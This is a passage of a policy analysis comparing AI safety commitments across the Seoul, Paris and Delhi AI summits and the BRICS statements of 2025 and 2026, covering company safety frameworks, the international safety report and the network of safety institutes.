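On the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, France's Mistral AI, two organisations from the UAE, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai. Tencent, a much larger Chinese company, attended the ministers' sessions but did not sign.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The framework would set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. The company would explain how it had chosen the thresholds, monitor how close its models were to crossing them and describe what it would do if one did.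 It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

The Hiroshima Code has no such stopping point. On paper, the companies at Seoul went further than the G7 had asked, and further than any government did at either summit. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so an American developer and a Chinese one could choose very different thresholds and both keep the promise.

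Brookings thought Zhipu.ai's signature was probably a test that would let Chinese regulators see what happened when a leading firm signed something the government was reluctant to sign. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined later, and the number of signatories reached twenty.

By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Chinese signatures are therefore evidence that Beijing did not mind its companies endorsing the idea of a threshold, but the companies have not produced one that a foreign government could examine.

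### What became of the thresholds

Most of the companies that did publish frameworks acted close to the deadline or after it. The November 2025 update to the safety report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025. The frameworks usually rest on what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which require a company to respond in a defined way if a model reaches a defined level of capability. Amazon, for example, has thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and the automation of AI research. If a model meets one, Amazon says it will not release it publicly without appropriate safeguards.

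Such promises constrain a company more when it writes them precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and commitments were often so vague that the researchers found it hard to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept its word. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The November 2025 update likewise found that risk thresholds are often implicit, so outsiders have to infer them from decisions such as delaying a release.

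In the Ministerial Statement, governments also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The British press release presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds. Governments seem never to have produced them. The thresholds in use are the companies' own and differ from one company to the next.

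The company frameworks may still matter in law. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also drew on commitments from the summits. Voluntary promises can therefore become domestic legal duties, but only where a legislature enacts them.

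### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report is the summits' most inclusive product. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), all the countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support it, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out before the Paris summit, and the latest came out in February 2026, before the Delhi summit.

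Rivals can write a joint scientific report more easily than they can negotiate a joint policy, because the experts can record their disagreements and a government can nominate an adviser without accepting the conclusions. The report has drawn on Chinese expertise from the start. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager at Concordia AI, was in the writing group for the interim version. At Seoul, Tse asked for the section on the misuse of science to cover chemistry as well as biology. Both full editions do, though others may have asked for this too.

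American backing has weakened. The United States had no nominee on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, while China and India did. This nearly reversed the American and Chinese positions at Seoul, where the United States signed a statement on loss of control and China did not.

### The network of institutes

At Bletchley the UK launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced its own. Other governments followed. In November 2024 these governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which leaders had proposed at Seoul.

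In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", much as the G7's standard phrase had dropped "safe". The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the leaders' text at Seoul but take part only through the EU. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute.

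The network's work is technical. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, its members completed their first guidance on best practice, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how outside evaluators can choose benchmarks, make results comparable and elicit a model's full capabilities. Common methods would be useful for any future system of verification, but they do not determine which results should stop a release. The American member is also open about its national purpose. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses it, says the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

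China is not a member of the network. Tse had argued at Seoul that a testing network should cover all the main centres of frontier AI development, and pointed to a government-affiliated think tank and two state-funded laboratories in China that already ran safety tests. No BRICS government belongs to the network, though several endorsed the research network promised at Bletchley.

The table shows how participation narrowed. The column on companies covers only the first sixteen to sign.

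| Government | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Home to a company that signed at Seoul | Institutes' network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
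| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | No |

### Did Bletchley agree only on words?

Critics made this objection within days. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* pointed out that the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng was still calling for a network of safety institutes after governments had agreed the declaration, and argued that he would not have needed to if the declaration had achieved much. The critics are right about the text itself, which does not oblige anyone to test, delay or withhold a model.

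*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that, three years after Bletchley, Britain's institute still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. It also reports, though, that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. Governments had almost no capacity for such testing before Bletchley.

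Defenders of the summits point to results like these. Soon after Bletchley, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) wrote that the relationships and trust built there were arguably as important as the commitments, because many of the digital ministers were the first in their countries to hold the job and had never met. Velasco and colleagues add that regular summits created deadlines, since governments obtained the companies' promises in Seoul and expected the frameworks by Paris. Velasco's co-authors include Bengio and two people from Google DeepMind, so they are partly judging their own work, but the twelve published frameworks and two editions of a scientific report are easy to verify. The network that Yi Zeng wanted also exists, though China is not part of it.

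The declaration led to action, but the most practical steps took place among American allies and partners or inside companies. The scientific report is Bletchley's main result for relations between the blocs.

Hall and Ray suggested that 27 countries may find it easier to agree on nebulous long-term risks than on divisive present ones such as election disinformation. China's record partly supports this, since it accepted "issues of control" and did not sign the more exact version. But India and Indonesia, neither of them an American treaty ally, endorsed both versions, as did Saudi Arabia and the UAE. At least four governments that now attend BRICS meetings therefore accepted a precise description of how an AI system might evade human oversight.

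## The Paris and Delhi summits: wider signature, no catastrophic risk

About sixty governments, including China and India, endorsed the statement from the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Nearly ninety endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later. Both texts omit the warnings made at Bletchley and Seoul. Neither mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control, and the Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk".

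### Paris: one risk by name

France and India co-chaired the Paris meeting, the AI Action Summit. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, according to an attached note, so it excludes autonomous weapons and nuclear launch decisions.

Most of the statement deals with access to AI, market concentration, jobs and energy. One short paragraph covers safety. In it, the signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on this, and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They also promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which in practice means disinformation. The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement. The Council of the EU (2025) had sent its members the same paragraph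 on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, so the leaders did not remove a stronger version at the last minute.

The Law Gazette counted sixty national governments plus the EU and the African Union as signatories in Paris, while The Wire, an Indian news site, reported 61 countries. China, which had not signed at Seoul, signed in Paris. The United States, which had signed at Seoul, did not, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series.

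### Two refusals

The British government said the text did too little. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK agreed with much of the declaration, but the government felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and dealt too lightly with the "harder questions" that AI raises for national security. A government spokesperson gave nearly the same explanation at the time, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The UK did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

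This did not convince Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Some also suspected that the UK was following the US, but a Downing Street spokesman denied this, saying "This isn't about the US" (*AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'*, The Independent, 2025).

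The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the best evidence is Vice-President JD Vance's speech on the second day. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) also quotes him as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

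Vance then criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for "policing so-called misinformation". The one risk the Paris signatories had promised to keep addressing was therefore close to something he regarded as an excuse for censorship. The Independent also mentions reports that American officials had questioned the declaration's wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". The statement did not mention catastrophe, so none of these objections were about that.

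### The seven pillars of the Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, seven months before it held the BRICS summit in the same city. The AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) has seven pillars, or "chakras", with at least one voluntary initiative mentioned under each.

| Pillar | Subject | Initiatives | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable access to AI and the internet | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" |
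| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide adoption of AI, including open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses | "take note" |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Security and public trust | Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note | "recognize" |
| Science | Research infrastructure and collaboration | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" |
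| Access for Social Empowerment | Access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging what has worked | "take note" |
| Human Capital | Skills and training | Guiding principles on reskilling and a playbook on workforce development | "take note" |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI's demands on energy and natural resources | Guiding principles on efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize"; "take note" |

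In UN usage, "take note" is neutral. Summits don't have to follow that convention, but the endorsers seem to have avoided backing some of these projects. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter itself, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from Carnegie India, a Delhi think tank.

A reader might expect to find dangers only in the pillar on security. It opens with the claim that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and to getting the most out of the technology. In the next sentence, the endorsers note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting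 the public interest". The pillar's only other sentence introduces the Trusted AI Commons.

The endorsers come closest to naming a risk in the phrase "potential security aspects", which could mean either protecting AI systems from hackers or threats that AI poses to a country. The British government leans towards the wider sense. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and, as Singh and colleagues describe, such institutes now test models for national security risks such as biological threats. A government that doesn't share those worries can read the phrase as a point about computer security. The Khaleej Times report *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* treated the passage as a cautious reference to dangers ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions neither.

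Word counts show how much the vocabulary changed in a year. The counts include headings, and those for Paris are from the version of 7 February 2025.

| Word | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| risk, risks | 1 | 0 |
| safe, safety | 6 | 0 |
| harm | 0 | 0 |
| secure, security | 2 | 4 |
| voluntary | 1 | 10 |

The Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", as a commentary from CEPA, an American think tank, points out. "Threat", "danger" and "misuse" do not appear either.

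The endorsers do describe some problems without using any of these words. They acknowledge AI's growing energy demands and stress the importance of efficient systems. They also treat unequal access as something to correct, and they encourage reskilling to prepare for changes in work. But they identify no way in which an AI system, or a person using one, might hurt anybody.

### When "safety" disappeared

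The text was nearly final before delegates arrived in Delhi. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already marked "revised", went to the member states' telecommunications officials on 10 February. It differs from the final version only in leaving the number of countries blank, listing the endorsers as "A", "B", "C", and containing a few language errors, such as "complimentarily" for "complementarity". The paragraph on security is word for word the same. The version that the Council circulated on 13 February, for the European Commission to endorse on the Union's behalf, has the same wording, including the errors. The decision to leave out risk was therefore made at least nine days before the date on the declaration.

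Earlier events are harder to establish. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) records that by 15 January the Commission had announced that it intended to enter into discussions on a text, but no draft from the weeks in between seems to be public.

Plans for the security pillar appear to have changed. Before the summit, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, called the pillar "Safe and Trusted AI", but in the declaration it is "Secure and Trusted AI". Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) reports that the working group behind the pillar, which Brazil and Japan chaired, was supposed to produce a "global governance framework for AI" as well as the commons. The framework does not appear in the declaration.

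The most direct evidence comes from DGA Group, a consultancy that co-hosted an event on frontier safety during the summit. Its *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the Trusted AI Commons began as an "AI Safety Commons" and that negotiators changed the name. It adds that the final text omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address. In DGA Group's view, certain provisions appear to have been softened "under external pressure".

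DGA Group does not say who applied the pressure. The United States is the most likely source, since it had reportedly disliked "inclusive" in Paris and its chief delegate in Delhi, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as the Oman Observer reported. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the pressure concerned the names of a pillar and a project. No available draft or report shows that negotiators ever considered a sentence on catastrophic harm, biological weapons or loss of control, so there may have been none to delete.

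The new name also changed less than it might suggest. The framework for the Trusted AI Commons still offers what *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, calls technical AI safety resources, including evaluation tools and red-teaming frameworks. The work continued under a label more governments could accept, although DGA Group found that the repository had not yet launched publicly when the summit closed.

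### Who endorsed it

A copy of the declaration on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes all seven G7 members, China and Russia. The United States, China and Russia had not all endorsed the same text at any earlier summit in the series. Russia and Ukraine both appear, as do Iran and Israel. Of the eleven BRICS governments, again counting Saudi Arabia, only South Africa is missing from this copy.

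Press reports give between 86 and 92 endorsers, mainly because governments kept joining and reporters counted different things. On 21 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two organisations. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) printed the same breakdown under a headline giving the total as 88 countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's copy lists 89 because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which is the later total minus IFAD. Singh and colleagues give 92, but one essay in the collection counts only countries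 and another includes organisations.

The Indian government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to the Oman Observer. The wording had not changed for at least eleven days by then, so the delay was not for negotiating the text.

The American endorsement is the most surprising after Paris. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation even though it rejects binding international rules. The declaration was easy for Washington to endorse, since it uses "voluntary" ten times and does not mention misinformation or inclusion. The United States also got two other things it wanted in Delhi. India signed a bilateral declaration with it in favour of an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply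 chains.

The UK's decision to sign the Delhi declaration is harder to explain. The UK had rejected the Paris statement for being vague on global governance and weak on national security, but the Delhi declaration has no passage on global governance and even less on the dangers of AI than the Paris statement. It does use the word "security", which may have influenced the UK's decision.

China endorsed the declaration despite sending few people to the summit, which DGA Group contrasts with the large American delegation of officials and companies. The declaration requires nothing of its signatories, so a government can endorse it without taking much part in the summit. Its endorsement by China and the United States is therefore weak evidence of what either government fears.

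### The case for access, and the complaint

India was open about having priorities other than catastrophic risk. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer before the summit that the aims were to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to project India as a provider of AI services to the world, and to widen access to computing power, data and algorithms. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India argue that most countries will use AI built by others, so what matters to them is whether it reaches ordinary people, whether it works in their languages and who controls the resources it depends on. They warn that if the leading developers shape the rules alone, those rules may lock in their lead. They reject the idea that these are secondary matters to discuss once safety has been settled.

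Some people who work on AI safety partly agree. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit, told Transformer that the field had "not done a good job" of bringing developing countries into the conversation and called this a flaw. A declaration about frontier models does little for a farmer or a clinic that cannot get a useful AI system.

Abhishek Singh also argued that the worst had not come true in the previous two years and that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park", although he accepted that the risks were still there. This argument is weaker, because two years without a disaster are little evidence that more capable systems will be safe. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned only the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. Governments can also argue for access to AI while acknowledging its dangers,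 as they did at Bletchley, where one short text praised the benefits of AI and warned of catastrophic harm.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a complaint from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. He said people in the corridors had talked about many risks, including child safety and loss of control, "with greater urgency than ever", but that these did not reach the official outcome. DGA Group also had the impression that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events but hardly at all when political and industry leaders spoke in public. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was milder, telling the news agency AFP that the summit's voluntary commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build binding ones on top of them (Free Malaysia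 Today, 2026).

Lucia Velasco thinks a meeting of this size was never likely to do more. She asked in Transformer why an AI superpower would discuss the national security side of AI with a country far from the frontier. She has proposed splitting the summits into a small group of leading countries and companies for advanced AI and a broad forum for everything else. On that view, the Delhi declaration is a reasonable product of the broad forum, but the small group is missing.

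### Safety outside the declaration

Safety did come up elsewhere in Delhi, where Bengio presented the 2026 safety report. At one session, ministers and experts discussed how developing economies could influence safety standards by acting together, according to an Indian government account, NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*. Transformer reported that a group of research organisations planned to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety. AI Safety Connect, which organises dialogues on international governance, held three events, one of them with DGA Group, as the news agency ANI reported. None of this seems to have led governments to issue a joint statement on risk.

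Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and India's Sarvam AI, signed a new text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can follow the effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. Testing in more languages may well make models safer for people who don't use them in English. But the commitments contain nothing like the thresholds for severe risks that companies had promised at Seoul.

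### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, says the two priorities are to seize AI's opportunities for prosperity and to foster "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" is therefore back on the host's agenda, although safe use can require far less than safe development. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

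## The BRICS statements of 2025 and 2026

Between the Paris and Delhi summits, the BRICS governments negotiated a longer text on AI among themselves. Their leaders adopted the *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, when Brazil held the chair. Five members, including Russia, had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so this statement is better evidence of what those five will accept. The partner countries Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba also endorsed it, according to D'Auria, who writes for the Brazilian presidency's website.

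The BRICS leaders used the word "risk" or "risks" ten times, compared with once in the Paris statement and never in the Delhi declaration. They did not mention catastrophic harm, biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. They were more worried that a few countries and companies would own the technology and everyone else would depend on them.

### What the leaders asked for at Rio

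The leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance because every country has a seat there. They accepted a "complementary" role for regional and other frameworks but wrote that fragmentation and duplication of global efforts "must be avoided at all costs". The strongest language in the statement is therefore about institutions rather than anything an AI system might do. The leaders did not say which efforts they meant, but the description fits the G7's Hiroshima process and the network of safety institutes, neither of which includes China or Russia.

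The BRICS leaders also affirmed national sovereignty, including each country's right to write its own rules, build its own research capacity and protect its own data. They wanted to avoid "regulatory fragmentation" too, which is hard to reconcile with every country writing its own rules, so they called for interoperable technical standards agreed by consensus. On safety, they said countries should address "both immediate and long-term risks in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which leaves as much to each government as the Bletchley signatories did.

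Most of the text is about access and development. The leaders called for cooperation on AI technology, "critical components", finance and skills, and for AI that helps meet needs such as health care, farming and energy. They encouraged open-source development and open foundational models, which others can adapt for their own purposes. They supported openness for safety as well as economic reasons, because outsiders can inspect and audit an open system. The G7, by contrast, asks developers in its Hiroshima Code to guard their models' weights against theft. A government could support both positions, since a company can publish one model and protect another. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them if the model turns out to help attackers, and the BRICS leaders did not discuss this risk.

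BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), the summit's main text, condenses all this into one paragraph in its chapter on global governance. The leaders wrote there that AI governance should "mitigate potential risks" but named none, so only the separate statement passes the test of naming a risk.

### The dangers they named

The table lists the dangers in the statement on AI and what the leaders wanted done about each.

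| Danger | How the leaders described it | What they called for |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime, data manipulation | Designs that help detect and prevent misuse |
| Disinformation | Realistic fake content that may manipulate opinion, incite unrest and undermine trust in institutions | Tools to flag falsehoods, media education, guidelines and regulation |
| Discrimination | Errors and bias, with women, minorities and vulnerable groups most affected | Independent audits and standards for assessing bias |
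| Privacy and copyright | "Exploitative data extraction" and unauthorised use of protected work | Data protection, fair payment, transparency about inputs and outputs |
| Loss of cultural heritage | Misappropriation or misrepresentation of knowledge and values | Multilingual training data and local talent |
| Jobs | Displacement, more intense work, threats to workers' dignity | Protection of workers' rights and well-being |
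| Over-reliance | Possible effects on thinking and decisions | Digital literacy and critical thinking |
| Environmental damage | Emissions, energy and water use, electronic waste | A smaller footprint for AI itself |
| Unequal access | Digital and data divides between and within countries | Shared technology, finance and skills |
| Concentration of AGI | Greater inequality and "new forms of technological dependence" | Ethical research and responsible deployment |

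AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

The leaders named six of the ten risks that recur in international negotiations: cyberattack, disinformation, discrimination and privacy, jobs, unequal access and energy use. Autonomous weapons and decisions on nuclear use are missing because the guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". The leaders also left out the risks that terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon and that people might lose control of an AI system. The non-military scope does not explain these two omissions, since both risks can arise from civilian AI.

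Four members had acknowledged those two risks at Seoul, fourteen months before Rio, and China had endorsed vaguer descriptions of them at Bletchley. One of the other members may have objected at Rio, or Brazil may have had other priorities as chair.

The leaders described the scale of harm from AI in mild terms. At their strongest, they said that fake content poses "significant threats" and that concentrated AGI would raise "serious challenges to sustainable development". The second phrase refers to a setback to development rather than mass death.

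The BRICS countries' commitments are similarly modest. They promised to "seek" a common position on a fairer digital environment, to coordinate in international forums and to help get the UN's new scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI running. They also promised to focus on research that builds up local technology. Their only commitment on malicious use is to "reaffirm the importance" of dealing with it together. Their clearest demand for outside checks is in the passage on discrimination, where they asked for independent audits. They did not ask for independent tests of dangerous capabilities, as the G7 had, or for any threshold at which a developer should stop.

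### Human oversight in the Rio statement

The leaders promised to foster a "harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans", and to give priority to human supervision, transparency and accountability. Russia and China both accepted this wording, which is broader than a promise about nuclear weapons because it covers civilian AI in general.

But the sentence describes how people ought to use AI and does not mention that a system might resist supervision or that supervision might fail. Even a government that thinks loss of control is impossible could readily sign it, though it would have had more trouble signing the ministers' statement at Seoul.

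The leaders were "concerned" that excessive reliance on AI may affect people's cognition and decision-making. Bengio and colleagues call a more advanced form of this problem passive loss of control. The BRICS passage is narrower, since it appears under education and the remedy is better teaching. The leaders were probably thinking of students and citizens rather than governments or armies.

The paragraph on AGI, headed "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", uses prudence mainly to mean fair distribution. The leaders wanted AGI to speed up economic growth, especially in developing countries, and warned of the consequences if it were "concentrated in the hands of a few actors". Most researchers who worry about catastrophe also worry about who controls such a system, but they question whether anyone could control it, while the BRICS leaders assumed that its owners could.

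### Dependence as a danger

The G7's texts treat unequal access mainly as a missed benefit. The BRICS leaders went further and treated reliance on other countries' technology as a danger in itself. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who hosted the leaders, used blunter language than their statement. D'Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, quotes him as warning against AI as "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". A joint text from the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) similarly describes capability as "concentrated in a few countries and firms".

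*BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, sets out the reasoning most fully. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher in Shanghai, says developing countries see having their own AI as a way to depend less on rich countries for technology, computing power and rules. Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology argues that international debate has fixated on security and neglected the gap in development. He thinks the world should ask how all countries can get and use AI before asking how to regulate it.

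The first argument is hard to dismiss. A country that runs its hospitals and tax system on a foreign model can lose those services if a foreign government or company withdraws access. G7 members learned this in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide. The second argument is weaker because it treats access and safety as steps to take one after the other. A country that adopts AI quickly has more systems for attackers to exploit, and a pathogen made with a model's help would spread beyond the country that built the model.

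BRICS cooperation may also replace some members' dependence on the United States with dependence on China. According to Jiang Tianjiao, China brings the complete industrial chain and open-source models, Russia and India bring algorithms and talent, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa bring "abundant application scenarios". The last three would mostly be customers, with China as their main supplier. Open models reduce this problem because users can keep running the copies they already have, but they would still need chips and new versions.

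The leaders were more cautious about export restrictions. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the Rio statement does not mention these limits. It comes closest when it calls for access to "critical components" and for avoiding "barriers to global AI development and supply chains". In the main Rio declaration, the leaders condemned unilateral sanctions contrary to international law, partly because they deepen the digital divide, but again did not mention chips. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India all want American chips and good relations with Washington, which is probably one reason the statement does not name the policy that China most resents.

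### New Delhi, September 2026

BRICS leaders adopted their next declaration in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, seven months after the AI summit in the same city. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports that negotiators first had to bridge differences between Iran and the UAE over the war in West Asia. Agreeing on any text that year was therefore difficult, mainly for reasons other than AI.

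The AI passage of the New Delhi declaration appears in a Chinese abstract by the state news agency Xinhua, *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (人民网, 2026), published on the website of the People's Daily. It has three points. The leaders recognised that AI offers "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all" (English version from Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). They described AI for growth and social welfare as vital to a just and prosperous future, above all for the countries of the Global South. They also commended the World AI Conference in Shanghai and its high-level meeting on AI governance for contributing to international cooperation.

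The passage does not mention any risk, human control or loss of control. Elsewhere in the abstract, the leaders express concern about rising military budgets and growing nuclear danger, but they do not link either to AI. An abstract leaves things out, so these omissions are only weak evidence about the declaration itself.

The leaders did address digital threats in a passage on information and communication technologies. SAnews' *BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (2026), from South Africa's government news agency, lists malicious software, data security, cybercrime, misinformation, hate speech, disinformation and deepfakes. Deepfakes are usually made with AI, so the leaders named one AI danger at least indirectly. They also expressed "serious concerns" about organised scam networks that exploit digital technologies. All of these are forms of misuse, and the remedy is cooperation among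 police forces, customs authorities, banks and regulators.

The clearest change from Rio is that AI has moved from the section on global governance to the one on economic growth. The 2025 paragraph called for mitigating risks and put the United Nations at the centre, while the 2026 abstract places AI near industrial cooperation and undersea cables. The praise for the Shanghai conference is also new, and was a small success for China in a year when India held the chair. Neither the Rio statement on AI nor the AI paragraph of the Rio declaration mentions a Chinese initiative.

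BRICS kept other parts of its position. The leaders again condemned unilateral sanctions and said that these measures deepen the digital divide. The Rio statement on AI also still stands. At their May 2026 meeting in New Delhi, BRICS foreign ministers committed members to implementing it and welcomed India's AI summit, according to NDTV (2026). They described AI mainly as an economic opportunity and wanted wider access to AI resources, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). The September passage may therefore be shorter because the leaders did not want to repeat an agreed text, rather than because they decided to drop the risks named in that text.

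Members' actions since Rio fit the emphasis on development. China Daily reports that they signed an agreement on standards in Bengaluru in July 2026, the bloc's first joint step on international AI standards. A China–BRICS centre for AI cooperation, which Xi Jinping announced in 2024, has held 55 events to match companies with partners and trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries. Neither the agreement nor these activities involve testing models for dangerous capabilities.

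### South Africa's dissent

One leader at New Delhi, President Cyril Ramaphosa, spoke about AI in terms much closer to Bletchley's. He said that the developers of the most powerful systems were themselves warning of advanced cyber operations, help with biological weapons and, ultimately, systems that "may become difficult for human beings to control". SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI companies should be subject to outside audits and government oversight, as in aviation and nuclear power.

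Ramaphosa proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and safeguards would strengthen as systems became more capable. Principles of meaningful human control would apply, and developing countries would at the same time get investment in their own AI capacity. Combining regulation with investment is a good answer to the claim that access has to come before regulation. Unlike the institutes' network, a BRICS mechanism would include China and Russia.

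He made the speech on 13 September, the day after the leaders adopted the declaration, so it came too late to affect the text. SAnews does not report that other leaders agreed to the proposal. The speech shows that a president could raise the subject at a BRICS summit, but it is much weaker evidence of agreement than a sentence that eleven governments accepted.

### China's parallel diplomacy

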